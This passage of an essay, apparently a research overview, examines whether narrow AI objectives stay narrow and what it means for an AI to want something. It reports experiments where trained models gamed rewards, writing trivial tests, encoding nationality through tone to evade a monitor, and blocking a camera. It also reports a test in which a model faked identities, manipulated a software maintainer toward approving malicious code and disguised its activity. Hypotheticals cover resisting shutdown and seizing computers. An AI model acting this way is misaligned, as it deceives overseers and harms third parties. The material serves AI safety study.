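Here a is the action and Z is the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means, which in this example is the person's position. If the person stays on the path by default, the short path scores 0 even if the agent pushes the person into the river, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the person would be in the river anyway.

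A penalty for pushing would also work in this example if it were larger than 9, since pushing earns 10 in total and the long path earns 1. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for cases in which nobody can write a good penalty. They call a part of the world *delicate* if we can't easily say what we want for it and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. Their main example is the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. We may not want the system to try to give its users any particular preferences, even good ones.

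For the chess program, we could treat its supply of computers and the operator's decisions as delicate. The program would then score renting computers as if it still had only its original ones, and get 54%, the same as for just playing. Any small cost of renting would therefore deter it. But because the program is only indifferent to renting, any small benefit through a permitted route would lead it to rent. If the laboratory gave it more computers, it would use them, whereas a program that counted wins on extra computers as illegitimate might refuse. Altering the board is harder to exclude, because legal moves also affect the result through the position. The designers would have to represent legal moves and edits to the file as separate routes.

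A second experiment shows that removing an incentive doesn't always prevent the effect. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. A system could therefore get more clicks by making their preferences more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated these preferences as delicate, which slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But the preferences still changed, and they changed somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. Nobody has a general way to prove that it is stable.

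The method also needs a correct causal diagram and an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone can't provide this estimate, but a simulation can. People also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly a moral question.

### Restricted searches and habits

A system with a restricted search may value winning by any means, but it compares only permitted actions. The real chess network is an extreme case, since it scores only legal moves. Restricting the search limits what a program can do, but not the effects it aims for. Suppose a program could play only legal moves but had an accurate model of the operator. It might choose a spectacular sacrifice over a slightly stronger quiet move, because an operator who enjoys the game is less likely to interrupt it.

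This matters more for the research agent, whose permitted actions include running code. A script could analyse data or break into another computer, so a list of permitted kinds of action excludes very little. The designers would have to check what each script does, which brings back the problem of saying which effects are acceptable.

The goals Ngo has in mind are most like habits. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be more certain that at least one arrives. Most people don't, partly because of the expense, but also because they think of the task as "get a coffee" rather than "maximise the probability that I have a coffee". If they had to bring about world peace first, they would give up. Ngo suggests that such goals make sense only within a familiar context, and that an AI trained on tasks like managing a particular factory might have goals of the same kind.

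One objection is that general intelligence may produce new strategies whether or not training rewarded them, since people have done many things that nothing in their past trained them to do, such as launching rockets. Another is that an AI that aims at success only by the intended route differs from other AIs in agency, not in goals. An AI that seizes computers to prove a theorem may want the same thing as one that just thinks, but consider more kinds of plan.

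We could test the second objection by describing the unusual plan and its consequences to the system. If the system adopts the plan, it had behaved narrowly because it hadn't considered that plan. If it rejects the plan, its goal or a prohibition may rule the plan out. A system that is safe only because it never generates certain plans could therefore become unsafe if someone suggests them or if its own planning improves. The researchers Gillen and MacDermott disagree about whether such planning habits would last as systems become more capable.

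### Limits of scale and time

A goal can also be narrow because very little is needed to achieve it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an AI whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. He argued that the AI would keep checking its work after making them, because it would always assign some probability to having miscounted or misremembered, so checking again could always raise its expected utility.

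Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1% chance that its count is wrong, and each check finds and corrects 99% of any remaining errors. If success has a utility of 1, the first check adds 0.0099 to expected utility, the second adds 0.000099 and the third adds 0.00000099. The gain never reaches zero, so an AI that valued nothing else would keep checking, and would build more equipment to check better. If each check also lowered utility by 0.000001, the AI would stop after two, because the third would lose more than it gained. People stop checking partly because they have other uses for their time. But a second goal of the same kind would not be enough to make the AI stop, because an AI that had to make a million paperclips and a million staples could go on checking both.

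Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines this claim and gives an example of a goal that seems to avoid the problem. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, improving itself or hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so Gallow concludes that doing either would be irrational.

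This is right about the trip to the shop, but not about what happens afterwards. The AI can't be certain that it delivered the milk. If it found that it had failed, it could still deliver some, and late milk is better than none. So it has the same reason as the paperclip AI to keep checking.

A deadline removes this reason. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing the AI does after ten minutes can change whether it succeeded, so further checks are worthless to it. A deadline doesn't make the AI switch itself off, because once it passes, all actions are equally good by the AI's goal, as the buttons were for a network that valued only the moves of a game. A deadline also doesn't limit what the AI might do during the ten minutes. A chess program whose goal expires when the game ends could still rent computers before the first move and lock out the operator until checkmate.

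Goals that repeat are less clear. Suppose an AI has to make ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the world's resources to check this year's count might provoke people to stop it, which could ruin next year's production. After many recounts, the risk of resistance would probably be larger than the remaining risk of a miscount, so the AI would have reason to stop checking. But a repeating goal also gives it a reason to make sure it is still running next year.

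### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, enforce a deadline physically. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for any remaining steps.

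Their argument for why the agent would not seek power outside the room has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves.
3. By that time the episode is over, and its rewards can no longer change.
4. So no effect on the outside world can help it get what it is maximising.

The agent could still seek power inside the room. If the operator leaves early, the agent loses all the remaining rewards, so it has a reason to persuade the operator to stay. It also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept that it might deceive the operator, but argue that this would not be catastrophic and that people could correct it by trial and error. They suggest, for example, asking the agent in a later episode for the best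 argument against its own proposal.

The agent learns how the world works from experience. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and these episodes become rarer as the agent expects to learn less from them. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the truth about the world is among the hypotheses the agent starts with. To meet that assumption, the agent has to consider a huge range of hypotheses and simulate the whole world under each, so nobody could run it in practice.

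Safety depends on what the agent comes to believe about its reward, which the room alone doesn't determine. The agent could believe that its reward is whatever the operator types, or whatever number ends up stored in the computer's memory. These two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If the agent believed the second, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changed the stored number.

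To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make a hypothesis less probable the more memory it needs to predict what happens during an episode. If a hypothesis needs ℓ cells of memory, they multiply its starting probability by βˡ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis that tracks only the room can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. One in which outside events affect the current reward has to track those events too, which should take more memory. They assume that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of this dangerous kind needs the extra memory. From this, they prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on safe hypotheses approaches 1.

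The word "eventually" means the agent could hold dangerous beliefs before then. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a 2021 paper on the same agent, offers only informal reasons to expect good behaviour in the meantime. The evidence for the assumption about memory is also weak. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among successful game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, but those programs had nothing to do with sealed rooms or tampering.

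### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves of

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that researchers can use on real language models. It addresses *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that its designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase all the reward that follows it. An early action can therefore earn credit for setting up a trick that pays off several steps later, even if no human understands the trick. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the future rewards with an overseer's judgement:

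- Ordinary training maximises the reward now plus the expected future rewards.
- MONA maximises the reward now plus the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer approves a step if it seems useful for the rest of the task, so the system can still learn long plans as long as the overseer can see why each step makes sense. Farquhar and colleagues proved, using the same kind of causal diagram as in the ice cream example, that a system trained this way has no control incentive over later states and rewards. It still has an incentive to control the overseer's approval, so training can reward it for making a bad step look good.

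They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards and changing only how far ahead the training looked.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

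In the second, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model avoided the penalties and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or colder tone depending on where the applicant came from. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance didn't change, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

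The third was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Each box added 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so blocking the camera and pushing in a second box raised the score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but agents trained with MONA did not. When the overseer's judgements were less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do well, but some planning horizons still gave good results without leading agents to block the camera.

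The overseer has to base approval on a prediction of what a step will do. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the rewritten text. The model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its writing, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA would treat the three opportunities in the chess example differently than a rule that counts only legitimate wins would. Locking out the operator helps the program win only later in the game, so the program would learn to do it only if the overseer approved of that step. The same is true of renting computers, which an overseer might well approve of. But MONA would not prevent the program from altering the board if that produced an immediate win and the reward for winning didn't distinguish a fake win from a real one. Farquhar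 and colleagues say the method can't stop reward hacking that takes a single step. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

MONA also limits what a program can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm.

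The proof for MONA is about what training rewards, so it doesn't establish what the finished system wants. A model that had some goal from earlier training could still carry out a trick over many steps, even though MONA never rewarded that.

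## What it takes for a system to want something

A chess program might aim at any win, at a legitimate win, or at a win before a deadline. Whether it *wants* any of these depends on what we mean by wanting. Some researchers and philosophers look only at what a system brings about, and others at whether attributing a goal to it helps us predict its behaviour. Others require the system to represent the goal internally, or to have a capacity for pleasure or attraction. The chess program wants to win in only some of these senses.

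### Getting past obstacles

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI proposed that an AI wants an outcome *in the behaviourist sense* if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles, whatever is happening inside it. His example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even if we had no idea how it worked.

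Yudkowsky and Soares use the same definition in the online material for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Learning to Want*, they write that an AI that wants something anticipates obstacles, adapts and stays on course, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they add that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not play out of a human-like passion for the game.

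The claim that a system wants something can be false, unlike the claim that it maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches doesn't want to twitch, because it stops when its motor burns out. It would want to twitch if it repaired the motor and carried on.

Soares gave the example of a chess program that wins however you move, so it reliably steers the game into positions where you have lost. One reader objected that the program will do nothing to stop you from tipping over the board or refusing to make its moves for it. The reader argued that if such a program wants to win, then we learn nothing about how an AI will behave in the real world from knowing that it wants something, and if it doesn't, then an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

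We can avoid this dilemma by saying which obstacles we mean. Suppose the chess network is playing a human:

| Obstacle | What the network does |
|---|---|
| A strong defence | Usually wins anyway |
| An unusual opening | Plays on and usually wins |
| Someone secretly removes one of its pawns | Tries to win from the new position |
| The opponent walks away | Nothing |
| Someone unplugs the computer | Nothing |

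The network has no memory, so the missing pawn doesn't disturb it. It wants only to win on the board.

A high success rate is evidence that an agent can get past common obstacles, but it tells us little about rare ones. Suppose the research agent completes 95% of its projects. The obstacles that defeat it can then occur in at most 5% of them. If ten different obstacles each occur in 2% of projects, and never two in the same project, the agent must be able to get past at least eight, because three that defeated it would make it fail 6% of the time. But if an order to stop comes in only one project in ten thousand, an agent that obeys it and an agent that works around it will have almost the same success rate.

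The definition also doesn't distinguish a system that doesn't care from one that can't act. A prisoner in a locked cell may want to leave but be unable to. The chess network has no way to stop anyone from unplugging it, so "it wants nothing off the board" means only that it causes nothing there. The research agent can do more, so we can learn more by watching it. If its code fails, it rewrites the code, and if a data source is offline, it looks for another. If its limit of ten computers is too low, it might take an eleventh or report that it can't finish. If it reports this, it wants the project finished despite bugs and missing data, but not if that means exceeding its limit.

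### Wants that follow the prompt

Soares argued that to finish long projects in a surprising world, a system must return to its target after each setback. On this view, being able to finish such projects is more or less the same thing as wanting in the behaviourist sense. Soares added that the target need not be the one the system's designers intended.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Soares. A system may be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X, since it might answer the same question about Y just as well. If it pursues whatever the prompt names, people can change what it wants by changing the prompt. But the usual arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought Soares was relying on two meanings of "want". In one sense, perhaps any system that completes a long task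 wanted to complete it, by definition, but it doesn't follow that the system will undermine people's tests and safety measures.

The chess program illustrates Christiano's point. If we changed its rule to pick the move with the lowest estimate instead of the highest, the program would start choosing losing moves, although its network would stay the same. In the behaviourist sense it would now want to lose, at least against opponents who were trying to win. The network steers towards an outcome only when combined with a rule for picking moves, and the rule determines which outcome that is.

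Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can extract a complete plan from an AI in advance and then switch the AI off, because the real world holds too many surprises. Even in chess, no one could write a reply to every possible line of play, so the program has to run again in each new position. An AI that directs a real project must likewise keep reasoning as results come in, so people have to make the running system safe.

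Readers who sided with Christiano replied that people could ask an AI for a good next step at every stage. They imagined someone rating the AI's work every hour by how much it seemed to help with a six-month goal. The AI might want only a high rating for that hour, like a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting them towards a distant result.

One of Soares's defenders accepted that an AI that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe, "but it would still count as wanting things". The defender argued that whether people can see and control an AI's wants is a separate question, which the definition of wanting shouldn't settle. They agreed that heavy use of reinforcement learning could make an AI's wants harder to see and control.

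Christiano then asked why Soares had written that language models showed little sign of wanting. If you ask a model how to achieve something, it suggests ways around obstacles, and with the right tools it often succeeds. The defender answered that wanting is a matter of degree and that prompted models already wanted things to some degree. Christiano expected that a system which earns high reward in many different contexts would probably come to want reward, or something that reliably goes with reward. He did not think long tasks were what mattered.

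Part of this dispute is about words. The rest is about whether a system that gets past ordinary setbacks would also resist an attempt to change its goal. Suppose the laboratory tells the research agent to drop its project and start a different one. The agent could have been very persistent about bugs and missing data and still switch when told to, in which case it wanted the old project finished despite those setbacks but not despite new instructions. If it hides the message and carries on, it wants the old project finished in the sense that the risk arguments depend on. Soares expected an AI that had learned to get past obstacles in general to treat a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle. Christiano didn't think this followed from being good at long tasks.

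### Predicting a machine by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer to describe three ways of predicting what something will do:

- From the *physical stance*, you work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature.
- From the *design stance*, you assume that the machine will work as designed, and you follow its program.
- From the *intentional stance*, you assume that the machine is rational, and you work out the best move given its goals, the rules and the information it has.

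By 1971, the best chess programs were so complex that even their designers couldn't predict their moves by following the code. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine like an intelligent human player.

Dennett did not claim at this point that the computer really had desires. An opponent who talked about its "goal-specifications" instead of its desires would make the same predictions. The choice of stance was practical. One person could play against the machine from the intentional stance, redesign it from the design stance and repair it from the physical stance.

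Dennett (1981) claims in *True Believers* that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great quantity. But people also use this stance on very simple things. Dennett applies it to a thermostat, and recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground.

One way to exclude such cases is to say that a system has beliefs and desires only if they explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) attribute this reply to Dennett in *AI Wellbeing*. Jonathan Bennett suggests a similar condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Saying that it wants food explains these behaviours together, while no single chemical explanation covers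 all of them and no others. One mechanism explains every switch a thermostat makes, so saying that it wants the room warmer adds nothing.

On the board, the chess network meets this condition. It can win by a sudden attack or a slow endgame. No simple pattern of pieces covers both, but "it plays to win" predicts many of its moves. Off the board, "it wants to win" predicts that the network will press the button for a weaker opponent, but it presses the buttons at random. Dennett called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the computer can only play chess. For the research agent, "it wants to finish the project" helps predict its behaviour across coding, experiments and correspondence.

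Making wants depend on what is useful to a predictor raises a difficulty. Anyone with a copy of the chess network can predict its moves by running it, without mentioning winning. Does the network then want to win from its opponent's point of view, but not from that of the person with the copy?

List (2025), who builds on Dennett's work, avoids this problem in *Can AI systems have free will?* by treating the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains how things move. On this view, the person with the copy can predict each move but still lacks an explanation of why such different moves tend to lead to checkmate.

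### A target represented inside

If agency is a real feature of a system, we can look for it inside the system. List defines a desire as a representation of a target state to achieve, or as a ranking of such states. An intentional agent acts on its desires and on its beliefs, which represent how things are. To control its actions, a system must also be such that it would not have acted as it did without the relevant internal state, and that it would act the same way in similar circumstances if it had that state.

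The chess network's estimates resemble beliefs, since they represent how likely a win is. A desire is harder to find, because nothing in the program stores checkmate as a goal. Instead, a rule directs the program towards checkmate by playing the move with the highest estimate. But the estimates rank the positions that each move leads to, so the program fits List's definition if a ranking counts as a desire even when the program recalculates it for each position.

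Some systems built on language models store their goals in plain English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The agents stored their observations, plans and goals as sentences, which a language model used to plan each day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

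Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the stored sentences meet the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires, because the sentences have meanings, they cause behaviour, and our everyday generalisations about belief and desire are largely true of them. To test whether the sentence about the party guides the agent, we could delete it, or change the party to a concert, and see whether the agent behaves differently.

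The written goal may not be the only one, though. The language model may also have tendencies from training, as when GPT-OSS-20B picked up keys that were useless for its task. When Arghal and colleagues examined that model's internal activity, they could decode the rough location of the goal and plans several steps long. Reasoning shifted this information from the layout of the maze towards the choice of the next step. This suggests that the model has an internal target as well as the one in its instructions. Decoding a target doesn't prove that it guides the model's steps, however. To show that, someone has to alter the target inside the model and see whether the model heads somewhere else.

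Ngo's standard for goals is more demanding. In 2020 Ngo listed six features that make a system more of an agent with goals of its own, each of which comes in degrees:

| Feature | Chess program | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None: its input describes only a position and a move | Some, if it knows which computers it runs on |
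| *Planning*: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Little: it scores one move at a time | Yes, if it drafts and compares plans |
| *Consequentialism*: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Yes, by the estimated chance of winning | Partly, since its instructions also limit the means |
| *Scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects far away and long afterwards | Only to the end of the game | To the end of the project, and perhaps beyond |
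| *Coherence*: the whole system works towards the plan it judges best | Mostly, though it can drift between winning plans | Unclear, especially if several copies share the work |
| *Flexibility*: it adapts its plans as circumstances change | Yes, on the board | Yes, in many kinds of situation |

The chess program does well on consequentialism and flexibility, but only within the game. A system can see a shutdown as a threat to its success only if it has some self-awareness and can consider events outside its task. The chess program has no self-awareness and can consider only the game, however well it plays.

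### Pleasure, learning and attraction

Many philosophers would say that these accounts leave out something essential to desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Nora tends to make tea, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that it would be a good idea. Theories of desire disagree about which of these tendencies is the essential one, and so about the chess program:

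| To desire something is... | Does the chess program desire to win? |
|---|---|
| to be disposed to act so as to bring it about | Yes, on the board |
| to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about | Yes, on the board, if its estimates count as beliefs |
| to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case | There is no sign of this |
| for it to appear good to you | Only if a high estimate counts as appearing good |
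| to have your attention keep returning to reasons for it | Probably not |
| to use representations of it to drive learning from reward | No |

The action-based theories in the first two rows are the most widely held. The simpler one seems to count too many things as desires, because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but may not want to. Adding belief to the theory doesn't fully solve the problem. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and whose nerves about this make her serve that way. Her belief leads to the double fault, but she doesn't want it. Some philosophers therefore say that a desire must have the *function* of producing the action, a function the player's belief lacks.

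The philosopher Galen Strawson defends a pleasure-based theory of desire. He imagined creatures that can feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act, and thought they would still have desires. The chess program acts but gives no sign of feeling anything, so if Strawson is right, it wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could act out of duty and take no pleasure in it. They add that if aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had desires without being sure whether they were conscious.

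The last row of the table is Timothy Schroeder's theory, which draws on research into the brain's dopamine system. Neither of our examples fits the theory well, though it might seem to suit machines that learn from rewards. The chess network learned by copying Stockfish, not from rewards. The research agent did learn from rewards for finished projects, but something outside the agent decided whether each project was finished, so the representation that drove the learning may have belonged to the training set-up and not to the agent. If the laboratory stopped training the agent before putting it to work, the agent would also have no desires of this kind while working. Critics find the theory hard to accept because it implies that a creature could desire sunny days without feeling or doing anything about them.

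The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes wanting in a behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get something, from *genuine attraction*, where the thing appeals to the person. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who wants in only the behavioural sense, because he is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off but finds no appeal in it. The chess program may be like this man. It produces a good move when given a position, but nothing suggests that winning appeals to it.

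Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction may depend on how the disposition arises. On this proposal, an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it chooses the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals, but not if it acts from compulsion or habit. A research agent that concludes it needs more data could then be attracted to getting the data. The chess network, which goes straight from a position to a score, probably could not. But the proposal allows an agent to be attracted to something without feeling anything, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary idea of finding something appealing.

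### The case that AI wants nothing

In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that computers have no wants because they are devices that follow simple instructions. A computer's behaviour can be too complex for anyone to understand from its code, but he doesn't consider this evidence of desire. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training and says it does not show "independent agency".

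Readers of the post asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computing. If they don't, then following simple instructions can produce something with desires. List answers the same objection by noting that one system can have several correct descriptions. A person is a collection of cells and also someone who votes for a party, and the first description doesn't make the second false. The origin of a goal doesn't settle whether a system wants something either, since people's desires come from evolution and upbringing, among other things. Fortnow is right that complexity alone doesn't prove that a system wants anything. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that an AI will behave as though it wants things, and a machine that follows instructions can do that.

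In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, the technology researcher Eric Drexler (2025) gives a reason to doubt that AI systems will behave this way on their own initiative. Evolution kept the features that helped organisms survive and reproduce, so the drive to survive is fundamental to them. AI developers select parameters for how well they do on tasks, not for whether they help the system survive. Drexler argues that by default this produces *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. The chess network fits this account, since it plays to win but does not start games itself.

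Drexler's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He argues that intelligence does not in itself bring a drive to survive, but he accepts that systems can learn self-preserving behaviour through reinforcement learning, from imitating people, or because of commercial pressure. A system can want something in the behaviourist sense without such a drive, since the research agent could be extremely persistent about a project and care about nothing else.

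Drexler also compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful. But sheepdogs want many things, so selection for usefulness doesn't rule out wanting things. Drexler could reply that dogs inherited their wants from wolves, and that an AI has no wild ancestors. But language models learn from huge amounts of writing by people who want things.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that we use the word "goal" for two different things. One is the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which apply in every context and go with a sense of self and an impulse to survive. The other is the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems, which do nothing unless someone asks them for something.

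Boudry applies this to deception. A moth whose wings mislead predators has no idea what it is doing, but its genes have a stake in the result, because they spread if the deception works. A language model in use has no such stake, so Boudry thinks it only appears to deceive.

Sitting idle is weaker evidence than it seems that a system wants nothing. Philosophers distinguish desires that are active now from *standing desires*, such as a wish for new skates that someone may not think about for days. A person's standing desires eventually lead to action without a prompt, while the chess network never acts without one. But the research agent can work for a long time on a single instruction, and what it does during that time matters more than whether it would have started on its own.

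*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an example from a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5, then unreleased, researched the people who maintained a piece of software and created several fake identities. It then tried to manipulate one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. The model was pursuing a goal that people had given it, as Boudry would expect, and it may have had no stake in the outcome. But in the behaviourist sense it wanted the code approved, and it treated the maintainer's suspicion as an obstacle.

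The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defends talk of AI drives by saying that people who build these systems find it "useful and predictive". Boudry answers that the group assumes there is no other way to make sense of what AI systems do. His criticism is fair if a narrower description predicts their behaviour equally well. Saying that Mythos 5 has a drive to survive predicts that it would resist being switched off after the test, while saying that it was trying to get the code approved does not. The behaviour Fourie describes supports only the second, narrower description.

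In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the speech researcher Joseph Keshet (2026) argues against a different claim, that language models are responsible for what they do. A thermometer reading of 22°C represents the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because the thought means something to that person. Keshet calls this kind of meaning *intrinsic intentionality*, and argues that moral responsibility requires both it and the ability to treat one's actions as one's own.

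According to Keshet, language models have neither. They learn statistical patterns in text, and when they write, they draw each word or piece of a word at random from a probability distribution. This randomness makes the output vary, but it doesn't mean the model is making a choice. Keshet adds that if the intentional stance successfully predicts what a system does, that shows only that the stance is useful.

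The point about randomness is right, but it doesn't show that the system wants nothing. Any wanting would have to be in whatever produces the probabilities, which would still be there without the randomness. Keshet's main premise, that a model's states mean nothing to the model, rests on older arguments that manipulating symbols cannot by itself produce understanding. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, would reject those arguments for people and machines alike. Someone who accepts the premise can still expect the research agent to work around a broken server, because Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, not about whether the agent will persist.

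### Feeling, interests and moral claims

Suppose the laboratory cancels the research agent's project just before it is finished. In the behaviourist sense, the agent doesn't get what it wanted, but this doesn't imply that it is disappointed or that the laboratory has harmed it. The intentional stance doesn't imply this either, since Dennett held that we can adopt it without deciding whether a machine is conscious or has moral standing.

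Whether the cancellation is bad for the agent depends partly on what makes a life go well. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. If wanting in the behaviourist sense were enough, every checkmate would be bad for the losing chess program. Heathwood's version avoids this result by counting only desires that are genuine attractions.

On another theory, only pleasure and pain matter. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that if pleasure is a distinctive feeling, agents built on language models probably don't have it. Schroeder, however, holds that pleasure is a representation that your desires are better satisfied than before. A designer could add something like this by having the agent judge, after each action, how much closer it has come to its goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents could have pleasure if Schroeder's theory is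 true. The example could equally make us doubt his theory, since judging your own progress doesn't seem to be enough for enjoyment.

A third theory counts things like knowledge and achievement as good for whoever has them, even if they don't want them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention Voyager, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves each new skill it learns in a library. They argue that there is enough uncertainty about whether AI systems can be well or badly off that people need to rethink how they treat these systems, though they don't claim to have proved that any of them can be.

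Having interests is also different from having feelings. A gene has interests in Boudry's sense, because what happens to it affects how many copies of it there will be, but it feels nothing. An AI could conceivably have feelings without having interests in this sense.

Moral responsibility and legal status are also separate questions. Keshet holds the people and institutions that design, deploy and use a language model responsible for its actions. Fourie points out that the law already lets companies own property and sign contracts without treating them as moral agents as it does people. A legislature could in principle give the research agent a similar status without deciding whether it feels anything when the laboratory cancels its project.

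## Whether a narrow objective stays narrow as systems grow more capable

The research agent has ten computers for its project, and so far they have been enough. If they weren't, would a much more capable agent still use only those ten? Arguments about this often start from chess programs, which search for a way to win only among legal moves.

*Chess bots do not have goals* argues that nothing in a chess program's training favours goals that extend beyond the board. It adds that training should work against such goals, because any part of the network used to model the world outside the game could have been used to choose better moves.

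That seems right for a network that learns only chess. It is less convincing for a language model, which has learned about computers, rules and people from huge amounts of text before anyone trains it on a particular task, and can easily use that knowledge. A commenter under the essay drew a similar contrast. AlphaGo had about 8 million parameters by one estimate and could learn almost nothing about its opponents from their moves, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to win users' approval by flattering them.

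The MIRI staff member credited the small number of outputs instead. We can't tell from existing chess programs which explanation is right, because they have both few outputs and narrow training. We would need systems with only one of these features. The imaginary network with three buttons has narrow training and an extra way to win. If it learned what the buttons did and still pressed them at random, narrow training alone could explain why it doesn't seek easier wins. A language model that can answer only with a legal move has broad training and few outputs. As the staff member argued, its answers would be harmless whatever it wanted.

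The staff member did not expect a chess program to become dangerous with more training, and guessed that most theorem provers are safe too. The staff member and the essay's author disagreed about systems trained to do many things. The author argued that every AI learns in a domain narrower than the real world, because no training environment is as complex. The staff member replied that there is already a huge market for virtual training environments, and that it isn't clear how realistic they have to be.

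The author also conceded that a language model trained hard at chess might learn search routines that it could use for other tasks.

### Habits, or a general way of finding what is missing

Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debated routines of this kind in an online dialogue, *Context-dependent consequentialism*. Their example is an AI that can carry out a six-month machine-learning project, much like our research agent. They agree that it has to set objectives, break them into parts, test ideas and revise its plans. They disagree about what it would do if it ran short of computing power and could get more by breaking into a server.

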